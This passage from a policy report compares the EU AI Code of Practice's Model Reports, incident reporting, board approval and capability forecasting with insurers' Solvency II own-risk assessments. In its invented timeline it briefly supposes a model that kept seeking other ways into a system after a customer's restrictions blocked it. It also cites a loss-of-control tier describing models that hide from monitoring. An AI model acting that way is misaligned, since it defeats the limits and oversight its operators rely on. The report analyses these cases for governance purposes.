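- five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- ten days of a person's death
- 15 days of serious harm to health, property or the environment, or of a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

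The deadline for the first report runs from when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the developer's response, and any actions it recommends to the authorities. If the developer doesn't know something yet, it says so. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving it.

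The initial report lets the authorities limit the damage, while a Model Report update shows whether the model should stay on sale in its current form. The developer may need most of the investigation's results before it can write the update. Insurers also have a faster way than the ORSA to report bad news. Under Article 138 of the directive, an insurer must tell its supervisor immediately if it no longer meets the SCR or may fail to meet it within the next three months.

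It is less clear which AI incidents require a report. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. That definition has no separate category for cybersecurity breaches, but the Code names them. A Signatory may have to report a break-in under the Code even if it doesn't clearly meet the Act's definition.

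Commentators have disagreed about OpenAI's reporting duties. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the Act required the company's report. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI did not file a formal report on a later discovery, known as the RubyGems incident. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI investigates an incident and then analyses whether the law requires it to tell the authorities, so the company is the first to decide whether an incident meets the threshold, which is unclear. The Code tries to make reporting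 easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A developer in doubt therefore has little legal reason to stay silent, though it may still worry about publicity.

### One model's first year

To see how these deadlines fit together, suppose the invented developer releases its first model with systemic risk on Monday 1 March 2027. In the Model Report, it writes that its justification would fail if it connected the model to laboratory equipment. Three months later, it wants to sell the model with that connection.

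| Date | Event | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Two weeks remain before release | Framework confirmed by this day |
| 1 March | Release | Model Report, or an interim version with the full report by 22 March |
| 28 May | The developer confirms an update about the laboratory tool | Update to the AI Office by 4 June |
| 1 June | Launch of the tool | Assessment and update finished before launch |
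| 14 July | The developer learns of the model's part in a break-in at another company | Initial incident report by 19 July, the next by 16 August |
| 13 August | The developer confirms a second update and sends it on 18 August | Update to the AI Office by 20 August |
| 27 August | The developer resolves the incident | Final incident report by 26 October |
| 18 February 2028 | Six months have passed since the last update | Another update, unless an exception applies |
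| 1 March | A year has passed since release | Framework assessment |
| 6 March | Release of a more capable successor | New Model Report |

The developer can launch the laboratory tool on 1 June even though the AI Office may not receive the update until 4 June. For the original release, the AI Office gets at least an interim report by the day of the launch. A new tool can change the risk as much as a new model can, so a careful developer would send the update before launching the tool.

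The July incident might affect different parts of the justification, depending on its cause. If the investigation finds that the model kept looking for other ways in after a customer's restrictions had blocked it, the developer has to revise its assessment of loss of control. If a customer deliberately used the model for an attack, the incident concerns cyber offence and the safeguards against misuse. The initial report on 19 July probably can't establish which explanation is correct, so there is good reason to allow more time for the update.

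By the end of October 2027, the AI Office would have three versions of the Model Report and three incident reports. The flood insurer's supervisor would typically have one ORSA report for the same year, or two after a bad flood.

### When a more capable model is always due

The invented developer can skip the update due on 18 February 2028 because its successor model is due 17 days later. This is reasonable if the successor arrives on schedule, since the company's staff can work on the new report and the AI Office soon gets a full assessment of a stronger model. But if the successor is delayed until May, the exception no longer applies, and the Code doesn't specify how soon the developer must complete the missed update.

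The exception could matter more to developers that release models quickly. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (November 2026) noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, or about one every 16 days. If a company kept up this pace and each model were more capable than the last, it would always be within a month of releasing a more capable one, so no six-month update would ever fall due. Older models would also soon stop being among the company's most capable, which would end the duty.

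This calculation assumes that each release is a new model. If several releases are versions of one model, a new version can't count as a more capable model under the exception, so the developer has to update the existing report before releasing any materially changed version. At Google's pace, that could mean an update about every 16 days.

Either way, the AI Office would receive plenty of information about the newest models from a developer that releases them often. It would learn less about older models, which may still have millions of users while outsiders keep finding new ways to misuse them. The developer must still update an older model's report when it has grounds to, but someone has to notice those grounds first. A scheduled review makes the developer check even when nothing seems wrong. The AI Office could ask any Signatory that relies on this exception for a short statement that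 the older model's justification still holds, with the latest monitoring results.

The exception for unchanged models creates a similar problem when releases slow down. If a pause like Anthropic's lasts and a company leaves its public models and their tools unchanged, it does not have to provide a six-month update on them, even though attackers may have improved in the meantime. An insurer has to repeat its ORSA on schedule even if it believes nothing has changed.

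OpenAI's public commitment on regular updates sounds weaker than the Code's requirement. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company promises to reassess at least every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. The Code requires the update itself unless one of the three exceptions applies. The two would have the same effect if OpenAI skipped an update only in those cases.

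### OpenAI's reviews before release

Most of the Model Report's schedule starts at a model's release, but the Hugging Face incident happened during research. OpenAI has added earlier reviews. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a process in which a model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release.

The review before staff use is a useful addition, because employees may rely on a model for months before anyone outside can buy it. EIOPA similarly expects insurers to consider major decisions through their ORSA before taking them. But the staff-use review wouldn't by itself have prevented the July incident, which happened before the model reached that point. OpenAI relies on containment during the research stage. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to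 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, and its frontier training now runs without a live connection. OpenAI's proposal for safety documentation during training would add a written check at this stage.

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, a Signatory also runs lighter tests during development, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its Framework, such as a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development or an increase in the number of users. If the results are worrying, it must test more thoroughly or carry out a full risk assessment. OpenAI's reviews would work well as trigger points. The AI Office can read in the Framework when these tests should happen, but it may not see the results until the Signatory submits a Model Report.

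## Board approval and the Code's rules on management bodies

Both an ORSA and a Model Report need internal approval before they reach a supervisor. EU rules require the insurer's board to approve the ORSA, whereas the developer chooses who approves the Model Report. The Code does, however, regulate how the developer divides responsibility for risk among its leaders and staff.

### What an insurer's board does

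An insurer's board approves the ORSA policy before the work begins. Under Guideline 2, it then takes an active part in the assessment, steering how the insurer carries it out and challenging the results. EIOPA calls this role "vital". Under Guideline 6, staff receive the results once the board has approved them and the process behind them.

Steering matters because a board that sees only the finished report can question the scenarios in it but may not notice that one is missing. The flood insurer's board might, for instance, tell the risk team at the outset to test a great flood in the year the €60 million loan falls due.

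A good challenge can change the outcome. The risk team's estimate of €340 million treats flood losses as independent of all other losses. Suppose a director who used to run a claims department doubts this, because the long storms that flood the valley also tear off roofs and wreck cars elsewhere in the country. The team checks its records and finds that years with heavy flooding have tended to be bad for storm claims too. It therefore assumes a correlation of 0.2, on a scale where 0 means that the losses are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. The company's need rises to €371 million:

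√(200² + 275² + 2 × 0.2 × 200 × 275) ≈ 371

Own funds of €390 million are only 105% of this need, which puts the company below the board's 110% limit two years earlier than it expected. The reinsurance it planned to buy would cut the need to about €321 million and bring the company back within the limit until the loan falls due. The remaining €330 million would then be only 103% of the need, so the company also has to replace about €23 million of the loan, which would cost roughly €1.9 million a year. It also has to correct its draft report to the supervisor, where it said it had found no significant deviation from the standard formula other than the size of the flood loss.

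Article 40 of the Solvency II Directive gives the board ultimate responsibility for the insurer's compliance. The board can delegate the calculations to actuaries or consultants, but it stays responsible for the result. If the flood insurer's ORSA had left out the valley, the directors couldn't have excused themselves by blaming the engineers.

Article 42 requires everyone who effectively runs an insurer to be "fit", with enough knowledge and experience for sound and prudent management, and "proper", meaning of good repute and integrity. The insurer has to tell its supervisor who these people are and provide the information needed to assess them. Under EIOPA's separate governance guidelines, the board as a whole should understand insurance and financial markets, the company's strategy and governance, financial and actuarial analysis, and the regulations. Directors can therefore bring different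 expertise, such as claims management or accounting, and not all of them have to be able to calculate an SCR.

However, the meaning of "the board" varies by country. Company law in some countries, such as Germany, provides for a management board of executives who run the company and a supervisory board that oversees them. Under Solvency II's delegated regulation, national law determines which of the two has the board's duties, and the management board has them by default. The executives who planned next year's growth may therefore also approve the assessment of its risks. Solvency II makes clear who is responsible for an ORSA, but it doesn't guarantee that those people are independent of the business.

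### Who confirms a Model Report

The Code calls a Framework or Model Report "confirmed" once it has received the approvals that the developer's own governance procedures require. No Measure names the board as the approver, but the glossary by Samwald and colleagues defines a "management body" as the corporate organ that sets strategy and runs the company (its executive function) and oversees the executives' decisions (its supervisory function). The same people may perform both functions, or national law may separate them.

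The report on the invented developer's biology model would count as confirmed whether the developer required its whole board to approve it or left the approval to its head of product, who may lose a bonus if the launch is delayed.

The AI Office can more easily find out who approves a Framework than who approves a Model Report. Measure 1.1 requires a Framework to explain how the developer will determine that an updated Framework is confirmed. The Measure has no such requirement for Model Reports, so the AI Office may have to infer who approved one from the developer's account of how it decided to release the model.

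### Four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 requires a Signatory to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation. It divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Signatory may allocate these to suit its structure, but the Code describes an arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient.

Risk owners manage the risks and the response to serious incidents. Under the presumed arrangement, they are executives who also run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product. These are the people who can change how the company trains a model or delay its launch, although their dual role may look like a conflict of interest. Risk owners can delegate parts of the job to the managers of particular products or research areas.

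At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the owners, including by conducting risk assessments. This executive must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that may produce systemic risk. At the invented developer, the head of product could own the biology risk but couldn't be the executive who monitors it.

Oversight is the responsibility of a committee of the management body in its supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, or of another suitable independent body. Someone, typically a head of internal audit, must also assure that committee or body that the company's processes are adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

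| Responsibility | Presumed arrangement | Lighter version for small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A supervisory committee, or one or more independent bodies | Mainly one member of the management body in its supervisory function |
| Ownership | Executives who run research, products and similar activities | The same |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who runs none of those activities | At least one executive with this task |
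| Assurance | A head of audit or similar, backed by an internal audit function or equivalent | Periodic assessment by the management body in its supervisory function |

The lighter version is for small and medium-sized companies and "small mid-caps". Under the EU's usual definitions, the former have fewer than 250 employees and the latter fewer than 750, and both have limited turnover or assets. This version doesn't repeat the ban on combining monitoring with research or product work. Combining them is probably unavoidable in a company with three executives who all work on the model. In these smaller companies, the management body might do its checking by, for example, approving the yearly Framework assessment. This is the only place in Commitment 8 where a board approves a document.

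The ban prevents one executive from holding both jobs, but it doesn't prevent the chief risk officer from reporting to a chief executive who wants to release the model quickly. Measures 8.2 and 8.3 reduce this pressure slightly. Under Measure 8.2, management bodies oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because, if the head of product controls all the chips, the monitoring team may get them for only three days before a launch, which is too short a time to test the model properly.

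Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture and gives examples of signs of one. In these examples, staff can challenge decisions about risk, have incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. The company acts on internal reports, informs workers every year about its whistleblower policy, and doesn't retaliate against anyone who, with reasonable grounds, gives the authorities information about systemic risks.

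Overseeing a company's processes is still different from approving a particular decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets out criteria for grading developers' frameworks, one of which is a board committee that oversees all decisions involving risk. The committee in Measure 8.1 oversees "processes and measures", so the invented developer could satisfy the Measure even if its committee first heard about the biology model a month after release, as long as the committee properly oversaw how the company assesses risk in general.

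### The Commission's study of Commitment 8

The study the European Commission published on 28 October 2026 examines how to interpret these three Measures and what developers should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 as the one most in need of clarification. Under the study's interpretation, a developer has to define the four responsibilities, allocate them, and describe the allocation in its Framework. The study ends with priorities for implementing each Measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

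It also connects all three Measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries. Measure 8.1 clearly resembles the "three lines" model that many banks and insurers use, in which business managers own the risks they take, a separate risk function monitors those risks, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. Insurers would therefore find most of Measure 8.1 familiar. The main element it lacks is the board's approval of the assessment.

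The study uses the ordinary methods of EU law, looking at the literal meaning of the text, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each rule. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that courts should read a rule so that it has a practical effect. The Code favours the method based on purpose, which one of its recitals calls particularly important because AI develops so quickly.

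These methods can lead to different answers. For example, a "suitable independent body (such as a council or board)" may oversee risk instead of a supervisory committee. If the invented developer set up a safety council of its own senior managers, the council might qualify on a literal reading, since it is a council and the glossary defines only "independent external", not "independent" alone. But Measure 8.1 puts the independent body on the same level as the management body in its supervisory function, and lists executives and operational teams separately. Oversight is also meant to catch mistakes that executives make or don't want to see. The better reading is therefore that a council of managers can support and monitor but can't be the only body that oversees risk.

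### Sign-off at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic requires board approval of risk decisions only in exceptional cases. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of the company's policy requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to that already posed by competitors' similar models. Requiring their approval makes sense here, since every developer could use this argument to excuse itself by pointing to the others. Under the earlier policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decisions and informed the board and the Trust.

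The Trust is Anthropic's most unusual safeguard. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company as saying that the Trust's arrangements are meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in Anthropic. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, it approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and the company has to brief it regularly (Anthropic). It also writes the closing commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), where it can disagree publicly. These powers give the Trust more influence over who checks a Risk Report than over whether Anthropic may act on it.

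The Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, so most of the board doesn't owe its seats to the executives. But two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company as chief executive and president. Anthropic also said in its 2023 description of the Trust that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

The separation is less clear below the board. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer too. If one person still holds both jobs, that person probably can't be the independent monitor in the Code's presumed arrangement, because a chief science officer is likely to have a large part in research. Anthropic could name another executive for the Code's purposes, and it may approve Model Reports differently from Risk Reports. In February 2026 it gave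 employees more ways to report suspected breaches of its policy, including informal inquiries, which fits Measure 8.3.

OpenAI separates advice, decision and oversight more clearly. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI began rewriting this framework in August 2026, so the details may change.

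Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a director but left the company's Safety and Security Committee in 2024. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI but not the board of the company itself, so he has less reason to worry about the next quarter's revenue. But the executives' decision to release a model stands unless the committee steps in, whereas an insurer's ORSA is not complete until the board approves it.

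Google DeepMind relies on internal bodies for safety approvals. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named several councils, including its AGI Safety Council, that could approve the company's response when a model neared a dangerous level of capability. Under version 3.0, from that September, a governance body within the company still judged whether the safety argument was good enough for release. These councils can include people who know the models far better than any outside director does, but their members work for the company whose release they assess.

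The directors who are independent of Google DeepMind's executives sit on the board of its parent, Alphabet, which also oversees a search engine, a cloud business and self-driving cars. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the shareholder votes and so can decide who those directors are. If Google relied only on the councils for oversight, it would have trouble showing that the councils are independent enough for Measure 8.1. It could avoid this problem by assigning oversight to a committee of Alphabet's board.

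Anthropic has gone furthest in taking the choice of directors away from shareholders and executives, while OpenAI has the clearest example of a board safety committee. But none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind has published a rule requiring its board to approve every assessment before a release, which would be the closest equivalent to what an insurer's board does with an ORSA.

### Is approval more than a formality?

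Sceptics can reasonably doubt that board approval achieves much. Most outside directors work part time and depend on the executives for information. A director may receive 150 pages on a Thursday and approve them on Monday along with other business. Few directors could tell whether a laboratory test in a Model Report was well designed. Approval may even do harm if it leads employees to stop worrying about a problem.

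EIOPA evidently saw this danger for insurers. When companies complained in 2014 about the burden of the ORSA, EIOPA replied that they should not treat it "as a compliance exercise", and that boards above all had to understand their risks and the capital needed to cover them. But a guideline can't make directors question assumptions. The flood insurer's board would have met the same formal requirement if nobody had questioned whether flood and storm losses were independent, and its estimate would have been €31 million too low.

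The main argument for board approval is that it settles in advance who is accountable for the report. If a flood ruins the insurer, the directors can't claim that they never saw the estimate of flood losses, and the supervisor can ask what they did about it. Approval also affects how the report is written, because a risk manager who expects an hour of questions from a former claims director is more likely to check the correlation assumptions beforehand.

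AI providers may need board approval more than insurers do, because their conclusions depend more on judgement. Martino Lena argues that nobody holds providers accountable for the choices behind their safety claims. Board approval would give the AI Office specific people to question about those choices, though it wouldn't make the choices correct.

Knowing who approved a report helps less if approving a bad one has no consequences. An insurer's directors must remain fit and proper, and a supervisor who doubts their competence can raise the issue. The Code has no such test, and the AI Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the company, not its directors. A developer could partly make up for this by recruiting a director who understands biosecurity or computer security, or by giving its risk committee a budget for its own advisers.

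A stronger reason for AI developers not to copy insurers exactly is that they update their reports more often. The flood insurer's board normally approves one ORSA a year. The invented developer produced three versions of its Model Report within eight months for a single model, and a company that releases models every few weeks would produce many more. If a board had to approve every update, it would either delay urgent safety fixes or approve updates without reading them.

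A developer could instead reserve board approval for the most important decisions, as Anthropic does for arguments about marginal risk. A risk committee would approve the first report on any model that reaches a new tier, and any update made after a condition that would undo the justification has been met. The executive who monitors risk would approve the rest and report to the committee every quarter. At the invented developer, the committee would decide on the biology model and its later connection to laboratory equipment, but not on a routine update that adds a better spreadsheet tool. The developer could set out this division in its Framework, where the AI Office would see it before the first release.

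## Business-plan projections and capability forecasts

An insurer's board approves the ORSA and uses its results when approving the company's short- and long-term capital plans. EIOPA expects these plans to include alternatives in case conditions turn out unexpectedly bad. To approve them, the directors need a view of the company's finances several years ahead. AI developers also have to look ahead, mainly to work out when their models will need stronger safeguards.

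### Projecting own funds and the SCR

The SCR covers losses over a single year. Guideline 8 requires insurers to assess their overall solvency needs over the medium or long term, as appropriate. EIOPA expects them to project their capital needs over at least their business planning period, commonly three to five years. Guideline 10 covers the same period for the legal capital requirements.

Suppose a fast-growing company insures small businesses, and its board wants to keep the solvency ratio at or above 140%. The company plans to sell many more policies, which increases its SCR, and to keep part of its profits, which increases its own funds.

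| € million | Today | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own funds | 500 | 515 | 530 | 540 |
| SCR | 300 | 330 | 365 | 400 |
| Solvency ratio | 167% | 156% | 145% | 135% |

The company makes a profit every year and stays well above the legal minimum. But its SCR grows by a third while its own funds grow by only 8%, so the ratio falls from 167% today to below the board's floor in year three, which a reader could not predict from today's ratio alone.

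To reach 140% in year three, the company needs own funds of €560 million, which is €20 million more than it expects to have. It could raise the €20 million, pay smaller dividends, or grow more slowly to keep its SCR below about €385 million. It could also buy reinsurance. The flood insurer's contract hardly changed that insurer's SCR, but a contract covering losses that the standard formula does count might lower this company's year-three SCR by, say, €40 million. The ratio would then rise to 150%, or to about 146% if the contract had cost €15 million by then.

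EIOPA lets insurers choose the methods, assumptions and confidence levels for their projections, so optimistic managers could assume high profits. EIOPA therefore also expects insurers to consider how much the result depends on those assumptions. For instance, if this company's own funds stayed at €500 million, the ratio would be 137% in year two, and the breach would happen a year earlier.

Insurers must also consider external changes, such as a recession, a new tax or a new law. From 30 January 2027, Directive (EU) 2025/2 will explicitly require them to analyse possible macroeconomic and financial-market developments in the ORSA. Insurers with material exposure to climate change, except small and non-complex ones, will have to test at least two long-term scenarios, one with global warming below 2°C and one with warming well above 2°C.

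### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

Suppose a storm costs the company €150 million in year two. Its own funds fall from €530 million to €380 million, and its ratio for that year falls from 145% to 104%. The company is then well below the board's floor but still complies with the law.

If the insurer then carries on with its plan, it will have own funds of €390 million in year three against an SCR of €400 million, a ratio of 98%. It would therefore breach this legal requirement a year after the storm because it kept growing. A stress test that stopped at the end of year two would not show this. With the reinsurance, the year-three ratio would be 108%, even if the contract paid nothing towards the storm. Taking on no extra business, which would hold the SCR at its year-two level, would have nearly the same effect. EIOPA expects insurers to identify measures like these, which they could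 realistically take after a bad event to restore their capital.

In a reverse stress test, the risk team assumes the company has failed and looks for events that could have caused it. If failure means own funds below the SCR at the end of the plan, the company has a cushion of €140 million in year three (540 − 400). It would fail if unexpected losses over the three years exceeded €140 million, or if they reached €80 million and the SCR was more than €60 million above plan. One possible cause is a series of court rulings that force insurers to pay for business interruptions they thought they had excluded, since these would raise both current claims and the estimate of future ones.

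Managers who choose the event for an ordinary stress test can choose a mild one. A reverse stress test makes that harder because it starts from the insurer's failure and looks for events that could cause it, although a team can still search poorly. The board can be fairly comfortable with the plan if the team finds only extremely unlikely causes, but should probably change it if an ordinary recession would be enough.

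### What the Code requires developers to forecast

An AI developer that has signed the Code has four main duties to look ahead, two connected with its Framework and two with each Model Report.

| Measure | Document | Period | What the developer sets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Framework | Until the next risk tier | When it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached |
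| 1.3 | Framework assessment | 12 months | How it expects to develop, sell and use its models |
| 7.3 | Model Report | 6 months | How it will develop the model further, how later models may differ, and which new safeguards it plans |
| 7.2 | Model Report | No fixed period | The foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification would fail |

The estimate under Measure 1.1 is the closest to an ordinary forecast. For each risk that has tiers, the developer must give a range of dates or a probability distribution and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. This duty makes sense only if there is a higher tier, and OpenAI's public summary may no longer have one for cyber offence.

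An estimate based only on training plans may put the next tier too late, because a model could reach it without further training if, for example, users find that it does much better with certain tools. Samwald and colleagues therefore require developers to make their best efforts to collect information for these estimates while a model is on the market. Under Measure 7.3, developers also describe how they will use other AI models in their development work. This matters because AI that speeds up research makes every later date less certain.

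Measure 4.2 requires a developer to act before proceeding if a model's risks are unacceptable or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be. The Code doesn't define "soon". A developer that forecast a 40% chance of reaching the next tier within a year would find it hard to claim later that nobody could have foreseen it. This gives developers a reason to forecast late dates or very wide ranges, just as insurers have a reason to project high profits. A recital in the Code reduces the problem a little by recognising that information about future developments may change.

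### Failure conditions and reverse stress tests

Of the four duties, naming the conditions under which a justification would fail is most like a reverse stress test. The hypothetical developer named two such conditions for its biology model: someone publishes a reliable way around the safeguards, or the model is connected to laboratory equipment. To find them, the developer had to imagine that its conclusion was wrong and ask what could have made it wrong.

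The insurer for small businesses can calculate that its plan fails at a loss of €140 million. The developer has no such figure, and its staff could argue for weeks about whether a newly published trick is "reliable". They could settle this in advance by stating, for instance, that the justification fails if a non-expert can learn the trick in a day and it works in at least 5% of attempts. This threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but the developer would have set it before it had a product to defend.

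The Code limits the list to reasonably foreseeable conditions, whereas a reverse stress test is useful partly because it turns up causes nobody had thought of. For example, a setting switched off some of Anthropic's biology filters for eleven months. A team listing threats to its safeguards might well have thought of hackers and clever users but not of its own configuration files. If it had instead started by assuming that dangerous answers had been going out unnoticed for months, it would have had to explain why, which leads fairly directly to faults in logging and internal settings.

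Under the Code, a developer has grounds to update its Model Report when a listed condition comes true. The ORSA guidelines attach no such consequence to a reverse stress test, though an insurer can make its findings triggers for an extra ORSA. Keeping the list short would do little to help a developer avoid updates, because anything else that materially undermines the justification also requires one.

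### Capability against safeguards

Suppose the invented developer's current model is in the second tier for biology. The third tier calls for much stronger protection against theft of the model, which will take nine months to build. The developer estimates a 10% chance that it will have a third-tier model within six months and a 40% chance within 12. If the chance rises steadily between those dates, the probability that the capability arrives before the protection is:

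10% + (9 − 6)/(12 − 6) × (40% − 10%) = 25%

This assumes that work on the protection starts today and finishes on time. If it starts three months late or takes three months longer than planned, the probability rises to 40%. The developer can control the start date much more easily than the date a model reaches the tier, so the most useful conclusion from this forecast is to begin now, while there is still a 60% chance that the protection won't be needed within a year.

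The 25% is not the probability of a disaster, because if the capability comes first, the developer can keep the model off the market until the protection is ready. Assuming the chance is spread evenly within each six-month period, the wait would average a little over three months. The delay would cost a lot of revenue if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime. Keeping the model off the market wouldn't stop a thief, because the weights would already be on the company's computers. To guard against theft, the developer would have to stop or slow the training, or move it to a more secure site.

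A developer in this position may want to invoke marginal risk by pointing to competitors' equally dangerous models. Signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in frameworks with the AI Office on 17 July 2026, and the Office emphasised that developers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). A developer that is late with a safeguard it had forecast it would need can hardly claim exceptional circumstances.

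The insurer's board learned of a projected €20 million shortfall three years in advance, and the company could close a gap of that size with a single contract. The developer has only months, and more money may not speed up the work much.

### What developers have published

Developers have published little that resembles the invented forecast. METR (2025) wrote a template to fit the Code, which includes a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers. The tables in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* that define the tiers for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control give no dates, though the company says it documents the conditions under which a safety justification may no longer hold, drawing on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts. It also makes a modest forecast by treating a single round of capability testing as a lower bound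 on what people may later get a model to do.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, sets goals for safety work, so it corresponds to the nine months in the example rather than to the 40%. Anthropic came closer to a capability forecast when it reportedly wrote in an early version of its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated AI development. The statement proved correct, but "imminently" could have meant a week or half a year, and because of the word "may", the statement would not have been wrong even if Anthropic had not met the threshold.

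Chief executives have made bolder forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) points out that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years. But such predictions aren't tied to a tier or a safeguard, so a security team can't use them to work out when it has to be ready.

The developers may well have given the AI Office better estimates. They can remove sensitive commercial information from a Framework's public summary, and that includes the date a company expects its next big advance. The Code also lets developers use aggregate forecasts produced with other providers, which could be published without exposing any one company's plans. The July meeting would have been a natural occasion to discuss this, but CADE's summary mentions only the monitoring of models in use, marginal-risk clauses,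 copyright and future meetings.

### How quickly a forecast can change

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, publishes its estimates and revises them openly. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. The authors considered that the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

The forecasts then moved in both directions. By early 2026, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought this forward to mid-2028. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and wrote that better models and evidence had made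 them "somewhat more confident".

Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. Once such a researcher existed, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this milestone soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

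The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7. In the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

They then forecast the date with several methods. Their main model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. A linear extrapolation of the models' research judgement gave July or September, and an exponential extrapolation of the speed-up Anthropic's staff reported from AI gave mid-2028. METR's own estimate is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The direction of the revision seems well supported, but a developer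 that had to name one month for its Framework could defend almost any month within a period of more than a year.

The superhuman AI researcher milestone is close to a tier under the Code, though it isn't one itself. OpenAI's third tier for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and can hide from monitoring. A superhuman AI researcher would probably meet the first condition.

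A revision like this could upset the hypothetical developer's plans. Suppose that three months have passed, the third-tier model hasn't arrived, and the new protection is on schedule, with six months of work left. Under the original forecast, the chance that the capability arrives before the protection is ready is now about 21%. New evidence then leads the developer to raise that estimate to 40%. The risk has almost doubled even though the security work hasn't fallen behind.

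Measure 1.3 requires such a developer to keep the timelines in its Framework up to date, so it shouldn't wait for the yearly Framework assessment to revise them. A Signatory that wrote a timeline estimate in August 2026 using assumptions like the AI Futures Project's would have needed to revise it by mid-November.

### Are the forecasts compared with what happened?

EIOPA's ORSA guidelines don't require insurers to compare old projections with results. But Article 83 of the Solvency II directive does require them to regularly compare their estimates of future claims, and the assumptions behind those estimates, with experience.

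The comparison would be easy, since each year's ORSA contains the actual own funds and SCR. Suppose the insurer for small businesses ends year one with own funds of €490 million and an SCR of €345 million, giving a ratio of 142% instead of the projected 156%. Lower own funds account for about 8 points of the difference and faster growth for about 6. The board should ask especially about the growth, because the figures for years two and three rely on the same sales forecast. A supervisor with both reports can do this calculation in a few minutes, even if the insurer hasn't done it.

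No Measure in the Code requires developers to score their timeline estimates either. Measure 4.1 comes closest, because the safety margin must account for uncertainties such as the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A developer can hardly do that without a record of how earlier assessments turned out.

Scoring a probability is harder than checking a solvency ratio. If the invented developer gives a 40% chance and the model doesn't reach the tier, the forecast may still have been right. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance is 40% and a rival developer says 10%:

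| Forecast | Score if the tier is reached | Score if it isn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

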